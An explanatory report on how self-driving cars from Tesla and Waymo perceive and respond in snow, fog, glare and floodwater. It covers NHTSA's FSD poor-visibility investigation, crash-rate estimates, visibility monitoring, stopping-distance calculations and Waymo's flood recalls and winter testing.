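Physical constraints help a car track objects that its sensors detect only intermittently. A man walking at 1.4 meters per second moves 70 centimeters in half a second, so if a gust of snow hides him for that long, the car can estimate roughly where he will reappear. Comparing lidar scans also helps distinguish people from snowflakes, because a snowflake that returns a pulse is usually gone by the next scan, while a person is still there. Rules like these need no training data, so they work the first time a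 car drives in snow.

Constraints based on prior knowledge fail when their assumptions are wrong. Many tracking programs assume that a car moves in the direction it is pointing, but a car on ice can slide sideways. A child on a sled moves faster and sits lower than a pedestrian. If the constraints are too strict, the software may discard correct readings because they look impossible.

A large pretrained model has learned from a huge general collection of pictures, which probably includes snow-covered cars, snowplows and people in heavy coats, even if the fleet has never recorded them. The best evidence that this helps is Rein, which is built on such a model and did well in snow after training on driving images taken only in clear weather. Adding real bad-weather images still improved it, so the general pictures had not completely replaced them.

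Such a model can also fill a gap with something plausible but wrong. The same ability that lets a network infer a hidden curb also produces the changes that Ning and colleagues had to suppress in their generator. In the snow-covered street, a pretrained model might correctly continue the curb behind a parked car, or it might mistake a man bending over a shovel for another mound of snow, because mounds are much more common. The car is safer if the model also outputs how much of its answer came from the current image.

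### Adapting while driving

A network normally stops learning once it is in the car, but adaptation during use lets it adjust to the current weather without labels. The simplest version changes how the network scales its inputs. Suppose that in clear weather the brightness in part of an image typically varies by 40 units, and a dark coat is 40 units darker than the road. The network divides by 40, so the coat differs from the road by 1. In fog that leaves 17% of the contrast, the coat is only about 7 units darker, and dividing by 40 gives a difference of 0.17, which may be too small for the network to detect. If the network instead divides by the spread in the current images, which has also shrunk to about 7, the difference returns to 1.

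This corrects a mismatch between training and use, and could help at distances where the signal is still good. But it magnifies the noise by the same factor as the signal, so it can't reveal a pedestrian whom the fog has completely hidden.

Stronger versions change the network's parameters during driving, for example to make its predictions more confident or more consistent from one frame to the next. In the snow-covered street, this could help the network recognize within minutes that the white mounds are parked cars. But it could also reinforce a mistake. If the network misses the man in the road, it receives no signal correcting the error, and adjusting it to be more confident would strengthen its prediction that the road is empty.

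Adaptation also makes safety harder to prove. A company tests one version of its software over millions of miles, but cars that keep changing their own parameters soon run many versions that nobody has tested. A more cautious design keeps the parameters fixed and adapts to the weather only by changing how the network uses its inputs, as Bijelic and colleagues did when they weighted each sensor by the entropy of its signal. Engineers can test this kind of adaptation before the car is deployed, although they still need recordings of real snow to test it on.

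## What do fleet records show about mileage and poor visibility?

FSD had covered roughly 8 billion miles by March 2026, when NHTSA reported nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust, one of them fatal. That driving did not prevent such failures, though it may have made them less common. The public figures don't show whether it did, because they rarely separate crashes or miles by weather.

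### Three fleets

If Tesla's customers kept up their pace of May 2026, their FSD total had reached about 16 billion miles by early December.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of studies supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports a 99% lower rate of minor collisions during highway lane changes with FSD than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on. The incidence rate ratio, which is FSD's collision rate divided by the comparison group's, was 0.01.

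The same kind of ratio would be useful for fog. Tesla could divide crashes in fog by miles driven in fog, separately for FSD and manual driving. The comparison would still be biased toward FSD if drivers switched it off in the thickest fog, because the most dangerous miles would then count as manual driving.

Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at about 1,000 cars in October 2026. That estimate is rough, since NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) gives the same number for the Cybercab alone, a new model without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had put only a small number of Cybercabs into service that September. If 1,000 robotaxis each drove 100 miles a day, they would need five and a half years to match Waymo's 200 million driverless miles. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop running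 at 11 p.m., so their record there contains little late-night driving.

Waymo has the most informative crash record because its cars drove without a human who could prevent a crash. But the IIHS comparison gives one overall crash rate for about 50 million miles, so it doesn't show whether the rate fell as mileage grew or how it varied with the weather.

The United States also keeps a public count of crashes involving driver assistance. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required carmakers to report a crash if such a system was on within 30 seconds of impact and the crash hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counts nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total, and finds that the number rises every year.

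The rise in crashes doesn't show that FSD is getting more dangerous. The count combines FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, and Lambert himself thinks Tesla's cars cover more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's. Daily FSD mileage doubled in the first months of 2026, so crashes would probably have increased even if each mile had become safer.

### Why falling crash rates would not be a scaling law

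To measure a scaling law, researchers vary the amount of training data and either hold everything else constant or change it by a fixed rule. Tesla changes many things at once. The notes for FSD version 13.2.1, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024), list 4.2 times as much data and five times as much training computation. They also list full-resolution video at 36 frames a second, half the delay between light reaching the camera and the car responding, and better camera cleaning. If crashes in heavy rain fell after that update, cleaner lenses alone could explain the drop.

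Zheng and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their own network. By that law, 4.2 times the data would cut error by about 24%, a rough estimate of what data alone might contribute.

Tesla claims a far larger gain for version 15, which it released to a first group of American customers in November 2026. It says the new version handles safety-critical situations 25 times better, according to *特斯拉海外推出FSD v15* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Under Zheng and colleagues' law, cutting error to one twenty-fifth would take about 27 million times as much data. Tesla surely didn't add that much between versions, so either most of the gain came from other changes, or Tesla's safety measure improves much faster with data than the average error in a predicted path does.

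How closely drivers supervise the software also changes. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, questioned Tesla about public statements that an update would reduce the need for driver attention and that later updates would bring fewer "nags", the reminders to watch the road. If drivers pay less attention as perception improves, the crash rate could stay flat or rise.

Poor camera visibility can also make the car monitor the driver's attention more closely, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.45.6*. Fewer crashes in fog could therefore result from more drivers watching the road, without any improvement in what the network detects.

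Drivers also decide when to use the system. Suppose they use FSD for 10% of their miles in fog, and for 50% after an update they trust more. If the new version crashes half as often per foggy mile, it will still have 2.5 times as many crashes in fog. Conversely, if a few frightening drives lead people to switch FSD off whenever fog appears, the crashes disappear from its record even though the software hasn't changed.

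Counting interventions instead of crashes would provide many more events, but a nervous driver takes over before the software makes a mistake, and a trusting one may not take over at all. The intervention rate therefore depends on both the driver's trust and the car's ability.

Differences in roads and hardware also make the records harder to interpret. Waymo has expanded to 14 cities, so its later miles come from different streets and climates than its earlier ones. The Teslas that NHTSA is investigating span model years 2016 to 2026 and have different versions of the driving hardware.

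### Crashes by weather and light

In *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance to about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In similar situations, the vehicles with automated driving systems usually had lower odds of a crash. However, their odds were 5.25 times those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and about twice as high during turns.

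The figure for dawn and dusk is alarming, but it isn't a rate per mile. The study started from crashes and had no data on how many miles each kind of vehicle drove in each kind of light. If self-driving cars did a larger share of their driving at dusk than people do, a larger share of their crashes would happen then, even if dusk were no more dangerous for them than for human drivers.

Dusk is also a poor stand-in for fog, because the air may be clear even though the light is dim and the sun is sometimes low. Self-driving fleets such as Waymo's carried lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the result doesn't show that cameras were the cause. The study appeared in 2024, so its crashes involved older software than today's.

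Tesla's public crash reports make it hard to repeat such a study for FSD. Lambert found that Tesla redacts the crash description in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version and the entry for whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Tesla treats the redacted parts as confidential business information.

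The remaining details include the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. Lambert has matched some reports to known fatal crashes by comparing these details with local news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further matches published in November.

With a crash's exact date and place, a researcher could calculate the sun's position and look up the visibility at the nearest weather station. This should work fairly well for glare. It would work less well for fog, which is patchy, and worst for dust, which a single truck can raise. It would also give only the number of crashes, so the researcher would still need the miles FSD drove in the same conditions.

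### From one fatal crash to a federal investigation

NHTSA's investigation is the most detailed public account of how Tesla's FSD behaves in poor visibility. It concerns FSD's degradation detection system, which the company introduced in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 28, 2023 | A Tesla using FSD hits and kills a pedestrian in reduced visibility |
| June 27, 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
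| June 28, 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to its degradation detection |
| October 17, 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, based on four crashes |
| March 18, 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, with nine crashes |
| July 2, 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 numbered requests for information |

The investigation began with four reported crashes in which a car entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD on. NHTSA gave sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of conditions that reduce visibility. By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and had grown from about 2.4 million cars to 3.2 million.

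In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD gave alerts only immediately before impact, if at all. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings with the same late or missing alerts. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla then assessed whether its update would have helped and concluded that it might have affected three of the nine incidents. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* treats this as an admission that the update would have made no difference in most of the crashes. That is a natural reading, though Tesla may have lacked the data to judge some of them. Even in those three incidents, the update might not have prevented a crash, since a driver who gets an earlier warning still has to react in time.

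When NHTSA opened the second stage, it wrote that the evidence raised doubts about the system both as originally deployed and after the update. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

The true number of crashes is probably higher than nine. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying and analyzing crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. It searched more widely to find them. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers eight more. Poor visibility may not have played a part in all 30.

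The crash count rose from four to nine while FSD was driving more miles and NHTSA was looking harder for crashes, so the increase does not mean that the problem got worse.

### The letter of July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) limits the investigation to conditions that a car cannot clear on its own. This generally excludes ordinary rain and darkness, because cars have wipers and headlights, and adjusting a camera's exposure may compensate for some bright lights. The nine crashes therefore provide little evidence about most wet or night driving.

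One request concerns the document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted during the first stage. NHTSA says it appears relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. That description makes it less likely that the title was a joke or a passing remark. The agency asks for the emails and meeting notes about the document and an explanation of how it relates to any design change.

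Tesla's answers to other requests would help separate the possible causes of failure. The company must give the greatest distances at which its sensors can detect an object and FSD can classify one in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cameras could detect cars up to 80 meters away in a certain fog, but FSD recognized them only within 30 meters. Better training might then help the network use information it had been missing. If both distances were 30 meters, more foggy recordings would improve recognition little, and the car would have to slow down or use another sensor.

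The agency also wants to know how long FSD takes to recognize that something has started to obscure its view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it hands over control. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 27 meters during each second of delay.

According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers' reactions. A driver looking out of the window could miss a silent yellow message, so even if the network detected fog perfectly, the driver might not take over in time.

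NHTSA also asks Tesla about updates meant to reduce false alarms and the needless braking they cause in poor visibility. Raising the threshold for an alarm usually means missing more real cases. NHTSA asks Tesla to report any such tradeoff, with counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses.

Tesla must also report its cars' monthly mileage since July 2024, with separate totals for FSD, Autopilot, other assistance modes and manual driving. NHTSA could then calculate the number of poor-visibility crashes per mile of FSD use. But NHTSA didn't ask for mileage by weather, so these figures alone would not show how dangerous a mile in fog is.

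In the letter, NHTSA quotes a public post in which Tesla said that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years and that its global fleet covers that distance every 3.5 minutes. Tesla concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". NHTSA asks whether this is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

The claim works out to about 206 million miles a day, roughly seven times what customers were driving with FSD in May 2026. People must have driven most of those miles without FSD. Those miles could still supply training data, but the conclusion also requires the fleet to encounter the scenario, the cameras to capture it, Tesla to find the recording, and the network to learn the right response from it.

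Tesla has also posted that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. When someone said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." A driver who believes these claims has less reason to take over when fog appears.

### Tesla's reply and its newer software

Most of Tesla's 24 answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24, including those on "Radar Saves Us", individual crashes, false alarms and the comparison of performance before and after the switch to cameras alone. Tesla said it needed the extra six weeks to find and compile the material.

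Both deadlines have passed, but as of early December NHTSA appears to have published neither Tesla's answer about the document nor a decision in the case. The full answer may never become public. When Tesla responded to follow-up questions in the summer of 2025, it requested confidentiality for the entire response, so no public version existed, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla has argued that releasing its material on reduced visibility would harm it competitively by revealing how FSD works and what it can do.

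That argument may be reasonable for software designs, but it is less convincing for totals, such as the number of crashes and miles driven in fog. Those figures would do little to help a competitor build a rival system, and they would let outsiders check whether FSD was improving.

An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek, so this one could run until September 2027. NHTSA then either closes the case or seeks a recall. Its findings about the alerts are serious, but it still calls the failure an "alleged defect" and has not determined that the cars are legally defective.

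Meanwhile, Tesla keeps changing the software. In its notes for version 15, which 纯电星球News' *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, Tesla promises better detection of standing water, debris, animals and potholes, and more natural speeds in bad weather. Detecting standing water better would improve perception on wet roads. Better speed control could reduce crashes even if the system's detection range stayed the same, provided that "more natural" means slower when visibility is poor.

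Neither change addresses NHTSA's question directly. A car can choose a sensible speed in fog it has recognized and still drive too fast into glare it hasn't. The claimed 25-fold gain is for safety-critical situations in general, so it can't be applied to fog, dust or glare. At the start of the second week of December, Tesla's version 15 had been out for only two weeks, far too short a time for a crash record to show its effect in conditions this rare.

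### Nine crashes and an unknown number of miles

To turn nine crashes into a rate, we need the distance FSD drove in poor visibility. Nobody outside Tesla knows that distance, and the possible values vary widely, so the table uses three possible shares of an assumed total of 8 billion FSD miles. The smallest, 0.01%, is the estimate that Bijelic and colleagues cite for thick fog in North America.

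| Share of FSD miles in poor visibility | Miles in poor visibility | Crashes per million of those miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1.1 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 11 |

Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles in all weather. Depending on the assumed share of miles driven in poor visibility, the same nine crashes could make FSD with a supervising driver look much safer than those drivers or nearly three times as dangerous. The comparison is also unfair because the reporting rules differ and people, too, crash more often in fog.

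Every rate in the table could be too low. Tesla may not have identified all the crashes, and the nine crashes it did identify may have happened when FSD's total was well below 8 billion miles. The table also includes only failures that ended in a crash. Drivers probably prevented other crashes by braking, so the rates would underestimate the danger of the same software with nobody watching.

Even with a known mileage, nine crashes would leave a wide margin of error. If crashes occur independently, a count of nine is consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from about 4 to 17. A trend would be even harder to detect. Suppose FSD drove two equal distances in poor visibility and crashed six times in the first and three times in the second. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time even if the underlying crash rate had not changed.

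The case is therefore weak evidence about how often FSD fails in poor visibility, but better evidence about why failures persist in a large fleet. NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust relatively common during driving, so a fleet covering millions of miles a day must have driven through them many times, far more often than it crashed in them. So a lack of encounters is unlikely to explain why the system missed these conditions, although the particular combinations that led to the crashes may have been rare.

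Finding the relevant recordings seems to have been harder. If Tesla had trouble consistently identifying crashes with FSD on, it probably had even more trouble with near misses in fog, which leave no dent or airbag signal. A near miss does little to improve the network if nobody finds or labels it, however many miles the fleet drives.

The dates fit this explanation. Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA seven months after it happened and began work on the update the next day. The timing doesn't prove that the report prompted the update, and Tesla may have been studying the problem earlier. But the fleet kept driving during those seven months, and the added mileage alone did not produce the update.

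None of this shows whether the cameras recorded enough to find the vehicles and the pedestrian, and the answer may differ from crash to crash.

Tesla could provide much of the missing evidence by answering one of NHTSA's requests. For each of two versions of the degradation software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", the agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training data, when Tesla added more, and how many real cases the software then missed. If misses fell steadily as Tesla added examples, and the alarm threshold stayed the same, a shortage of examples was probably much of the problem. If the software still missed such scenes after training on many thousands of them, more ordinary miles would be unlikely to fix the problem.

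## Can a car tell when it sees too poorly, and what should it do then?

A car can estimate how far away it would detect a pedestrian, and then drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. Either step can fail even if the other works. In Tesla's poor-visibility crashes, the cars warned their drivers too late or not at all. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected floodwater on a road and slowed down, but still drove into it.

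### Measuring the view

The simplest checks are for faults on the car itself. Mud on a lens produces a patch that stays the same while the rest of the picture moves, and water drops blur the edges in one area. A dirty lidar window reflects part of each pulse back. The car can run a wiper or a heater before it changes speed. These checks need little training data, but they don't cover fog, which can make even a clean camera useless.

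To measure fog, the car can compare similar objects at known distances. Suppose two identical dark lampposts stand against the sky, 20 and 40 meters away, with contrasts of 30% and 9%. Koschmieder's law says that contrast falls as e^(−βd), so the ratio of the two contrasts gives β:

> β = ln(0.30 / 0.09) / (40 − 20) ≈ 0.06 per meter

Visibility is about 3 divided by β, or 50 meters. Lidar or a map can supply the distances to the posts. A car with only cameras has to estimate them, so its result is rougher. The result also describes only the air between the car and the posts, and the fog may be thicker beyond them.

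Another method tracks how far away the network first detects the objects that the car passes. If it first detects a parked car at 35 meters, it missed that car at 100 meters. If the network normally detects parked cars at 120 meters but first detected each of the last ten between 30 and 40, its range has shrunk, whatever the reason. This method works with cameras alone, and it measures detection directly instead of inferring it from how clear the air is. But it only works when there are objects to detect, and it leaves out those that the network never detects.

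A fleet could turn these late detections into training data. Software would pair each image with the distance at which the car eventually detected the objects ahead, and engineers would train a second network to predict that distance from the image. Because ordinary driving produces these labels without human work, more miles could improve a car's estimate of how far it can see, even in fog where they can't help it see farther.

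### Comparing one sensor with another

A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare what they detect. Suppose its camera normally detects 95% of the vehicles that its radar tracks 50 to 80 meters ahead. If the camera detects only 8 of the next 20, the probability of a result that bad by chance is less than one in a billion. The camera isn't necessarily at fault, because the radar may be picking up phantom echoes. A third sensor or a measurement of the fog can help show which one is wrong.

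A car has more trouble telling that it sees poorly when it has only one kind of sensor. Eight cameras in the same fog lose the same contrast, so they may all show an empty road. If two sensors each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If fog causes all the misses and affects both sensors alike, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 cases, and the car gets no conflicting readings to warn it. Extra cameras help when mud or sunlight blocks one lens and another covers the same view. Different kinds of sensors can also fail together, for example when slush covers the whole front of the car.

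### Confident and wrong

A network usually attaches a probability to each prediction, but a car that slows down only when that probability is low may fail to slow down when it sees poorly. Training adjusts the probabilities to fit the training recordings. In clear weather, a patch of road with no edges is almost always empty, so the network learns to label it empty with high confidence. Fog can remove a pedestrian's edges too, and the network may then label the road empty just as confidently.

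Even correct probabilities would be a poor warning that the car can't see well. In the earlier sensor fusion example, the chance of a pedestrian at a certain spot was one in 10,000. On a clear day, a blank picture cuts that chance to about one in a million, so the correct confidence that the road is empty is 99.9999%. In thick fog, a blank picture leaves the chance unchanged, so the correct confidence is 99.99%. Both figures look reassuring.

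A more useful number is the chance that the network would detect a pedestrian if one were there. In this example it is 99% on the clear day and close to zero in the fog. A car that tracks this number can treat the foggy spot as unseen road instead of empty road.

Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The outputs often differ on an unfamiliar scene, which is a useful warning. But if all the networks trained on clear weather, they all learned to treat blank patches as empty space, and they may make the same mistake.

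A novelty detector measures how far the network's internal description of an image is from its descriptions of the training images. It could catch a car's first sandstorm, but it could also raise a false alarm at a street parade in bright sunshine, because unfamiliar scenes aren't always hard to see. For a large fleet, false alarms matter less than missed warnings, which more miles can make more common. Once developers have added thousands of hours of fog to the training data, fog is no longer unfamiliar and the detector stops flagging it, even though a pedestrian 150 meters away is still invisible.

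### Misses and false alarms

Any monitor needs a threshold. Setting it to miss fewer cases of poor sensing causes more false alarms, and vice versa. In a made-up example, if a car's sensing is dangerously poor on one mile in 1,000, then 100,000 miles would include 100 poor miles and 99,900 good ones.

| Threshold | Poor miles missed | Good miles with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (5%) | 999 (1%) |
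| High | 30 (30%) | 10 (0.01%) |

With the low threshold, the monitor raises a false alarm on only 1% of good miles, but 91% of its alarms are false. A robotaxi that stopped at every alarm would block traffic unnecessarily about a thousand times. A human supervisor who gets ten false alarms for each real one will probably start to ignore them. A graded response makes the tradeoff less severe, because slowing by 10% on weak evidence causes little disruption.

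Neither Tesla nor Waymo appears to have published these two error rates for real fog, snow or glare. Without them, outsiders can't tell how well either company's monitor works.

### How slow is slow enough?

Once the car has an estimate of its range, it can calculate a safe speed. It travels some distance before the brakes act, and more while they do:

> stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

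The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds. A deceleration of 6 m/s² is firm braking on a road with good grip, and 2.5 m/s² is a reasonable value for snow.

| Speed and surface | During the delay | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h (62 mph), good grip | 13.9 m | 64.3 m | 78.2 m |
| 50 km/h (31 mph), good grip | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | 23.0 m |
| 50 km/h (31 mph), snow | 6.9 m | 38.6 m | 45.5 m |

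A well-trained camera network should detect the earlier pedestrian in the dark coat from 30 meters away in fog with 50-meter visibility. If the car is traveling at 50 km/h on a road with good grip, it stops 7 meters short of him. At the same speed on snow, it hits him at 32 km/h. If it is traveling at 100 km/h, it hits him at 87 km/h even with good grip.

Solving the formula for speed gives the fastest the car can go and still stop within its detection range:

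| Range for detecting a pedestrian | Top speed, good grip | Top speed, snow |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 78 km/h (48 mph) | 53 km/h (33 mph) |
| 30 m | 58 km/h (36 mph) | 40 km/h (25 mph) |
| 10 m | 30 km/h (19 mph) | 21 km/h (13 mph) |
| 5 m | 19 km/h (12 mph) | 14 km/h (9 mph) |

On city streets, a car that slows down doesn't need to see very far. A range of 30 meters is enough at ordinary city speeds on a wet road, and at somewhat lower speeds on snow. The car then has much less need to detect the pedestrian 150 meters away, whom no camera network could find.

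Slowing down is riskier on a freeway, where a car that drops to 58 km/h in fog may have a truck behind it doing 100 km/h, with a driver who can't see any farther. Stopping in the lane is even more dangerous, so the car needs to find an exit or a wide shoulder before its sensing range shrinks too far. The safe speed is also lower on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, because two cars approaching each other have to stop within the same stretch of visible road.

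Late detection also uses up the margin. Suppose a car enters a fog bank at 100 km/h and its detection range drops at once to 30 meters. It needs 56 meters to slow to 58 km/h, and until then it is moving too fast to stop for anything it detects. A warning from a car farther ahead would solve this. Waymo describes each of its vehicles as a mobile weather station that shares its data with the rest of the fleet in the city.

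A supervised car needs even earlier warning. If the driver takes two seconds to look up and brake, a car going 100 km/h travels about 120 meters before it stops. In Tesla's poor-visibility crashes, the alerts came too late to give any driver that much distance.

Slowing down doesn't help when the range is close to zero, as in a whiteout or behind a lens that the wipers can't clear. The car has to stop instead, preferably a little before the range drops that far.

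### A car that slowed when it should have stopped

Floodwater is another hazard that a lower speed doesn't remove. Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of muddy water but can't show whether it is 10 centimeters or a meter deep.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. This was evidently the car that a storm swept away in San Antonio, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

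The sensors had worked, but the rule for what to do next was wrong. More recordings of floods might have raised the system's confidence estimate that the water was too deep, but Waymo did not wait for them. On the same day, it used weather limits and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on high-speed roads. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

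The temporary limits did not prevent a second case. On May 20 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck (TTNews, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). The storm caught at least one other Waymo car (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*, 2026). Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston; service in San Antonio was already halted. It also suspended freeway rides across the country while it updated its software for construction zones and flooded roads (Tolomia, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*, 2026).

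Weather limits work only if warnings arrive before the flooding and cover the right streets. By the time Waymo reopened its San Antonio service in September, it had changed its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain and improved its detection of floodwater. Its cars had also driven there for a few weeks without customers, so the company could test the changes with less risk.

### What stopping costs

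On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco, and a Waymo car stopped in front of the water. This was the right decision by the standard of the recall, but the car blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several robotaxis caused jams that day, and Waymo suspended the service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo said it had tracked the storm and already reduced its fleet, according to an entry in an incident registry (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

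A storm can stop dozens of self-driving cars in the same hour. A power cut had a similar effect in December 2025, when nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) reports that some robotaxis halted in traffic and added to the gridlock. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. Both accounts can be true. An operator that relies on stopping as its safe response needs enough people to move the cars when they all stop at once.

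Parking the fleet before bad weather arrives is easier. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning. It paused service again, this time across the Bay Area, from 4 a.m. on November 23, 2026, ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

The operator loses fares during these pauses. If each car takes in $300 a day, which is only a guess, a fleet of 500 loses $150,000 for each day it is paused. At the same rate, the few dozen cars in San Antonio would have lost more than $1 million in five months. Passengers also lose the service when walking and waiting for a bus are least pleasant. And the operator misses the chance to record the weather its network has been trained on least.

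Parking the cars could also cause crashes if Waymo's lower overall crash rate holds in storms, because some stranded passengers will travel with a human driver instead.

### Better than whom?

One possible standard is that a driverless car should crash no more often than people do in the same weather. This is fair because it allows for snowy roads being more dangerous than dry ones. But the human crash rate includes people who drive far too fast for what they can see, and it leaves out those who stayed home because of the weather.

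Whether a robotaxi that meets this standard reduces crashes depends on what its passengers would otherwise do. Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles in snow and the robotaxi has 6. If every passenger would otherwise have gone by human-driven car, the robotaxi prevents 2 crashes per million miles. If half of them would have stayed at home, a million robotaxi miles replace 500,000 human-driven miles, which would have produced 4 crashes, so the robotaxi adds 2. Total crashes stay the same if 75% of its passengers would have gone by human-driven car.

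This calculation leaves out the value of the trips, and a nurse's journey to a hospital is worth some risk. But it does support different standards for different days. In ordinary rain or light snow, most people travel anyway, so it seems reasonable to require a self-driving car to match a careful human driver. When a city asks people to avoid nonessential travel, as San Francisco did before the November storms, people would often otherwise not drive at all, so Waymo's decision to park looks right.

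Engineers can check the stopping-distance rule without waiting for crashes. For each moment of a recorded drive, they can compare the car's speed with the distance at which it could detect a pedestrian. Human drivers often break this rule in fog. A driverless car that followed it would be safer than many of them in a city, though on a fast freeway it would need to exit early.

### Learning to drive in snow

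Waymo has prepared for snow with more than road mileage. By October 2025, it had driven tens of thousands of snowy miles in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also had cars lose traction on ice on closed courses, since this is hard to practice safely in traffic, and simulated rare events such as a snowstorm in New Orleans. Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road, and lowers the car's speed, acceleration and braking when grip is poor. Adjusting for grip matters because a car that assumes it can brake at 6 m/s² on snow will underestimate its stopping distance by half.

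Denver had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century in 2025–26, so Waymo's cars there met hardly any snow, as Metzger reported in Westword, a local paper. Waymo told the television station Denver7 that what one car learns benefits the whole fleet, including from routine snowstorms in Minneapolis. This is a fair answer for falling snow, which looks much the same in both cities, but a weaker one for plowing, parking and road closures. Waymo itself told PhillyVoice that it was learning "how each city responds to snow." Its footage from Philadelphia showed a car on a lightly dusted street that plows had just cleared, while conditions were harder in New York, Denver and Detroit.

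In February 2026, Waymo was still validating its newest system in some of the country's snowiest cities (Waymo, 2026). It opened to the public in Denver on September 1, with dozens of cars covering 60 square miles (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). Driverless testing in downtown Detroit followed in early October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). Tesla's robotaxis were on Detroit's streets by November, so two fleets with very different sensors may face the same snowstorms.

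Other operators offer only small examples so far. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026) mentions an autonomous vehicle that SouthWest Transit, a suburban transit agency, had on the road in December 2025. It had an engineer aboard, so it is weak evidence of how a driverless fleet would manage.

By early December 2026, neither Waymo nor Tesla appeared to have published results from the new winter. Denver could supply the first useful ones. If Waymo runs 50 cars there for 100 miles a day and snow affects 30 days, the fleet will cover 150,000 snowy miles by spring. The two earlier estimates of the crash-free snowy miles needed for a comparison with human drivers were 160,000 and 1.6 million, so the fleet would nearly reach the lower estimate but cover less than a tenth of the higher one. The total will be smaller if the cars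 stay parked on some snowy days.
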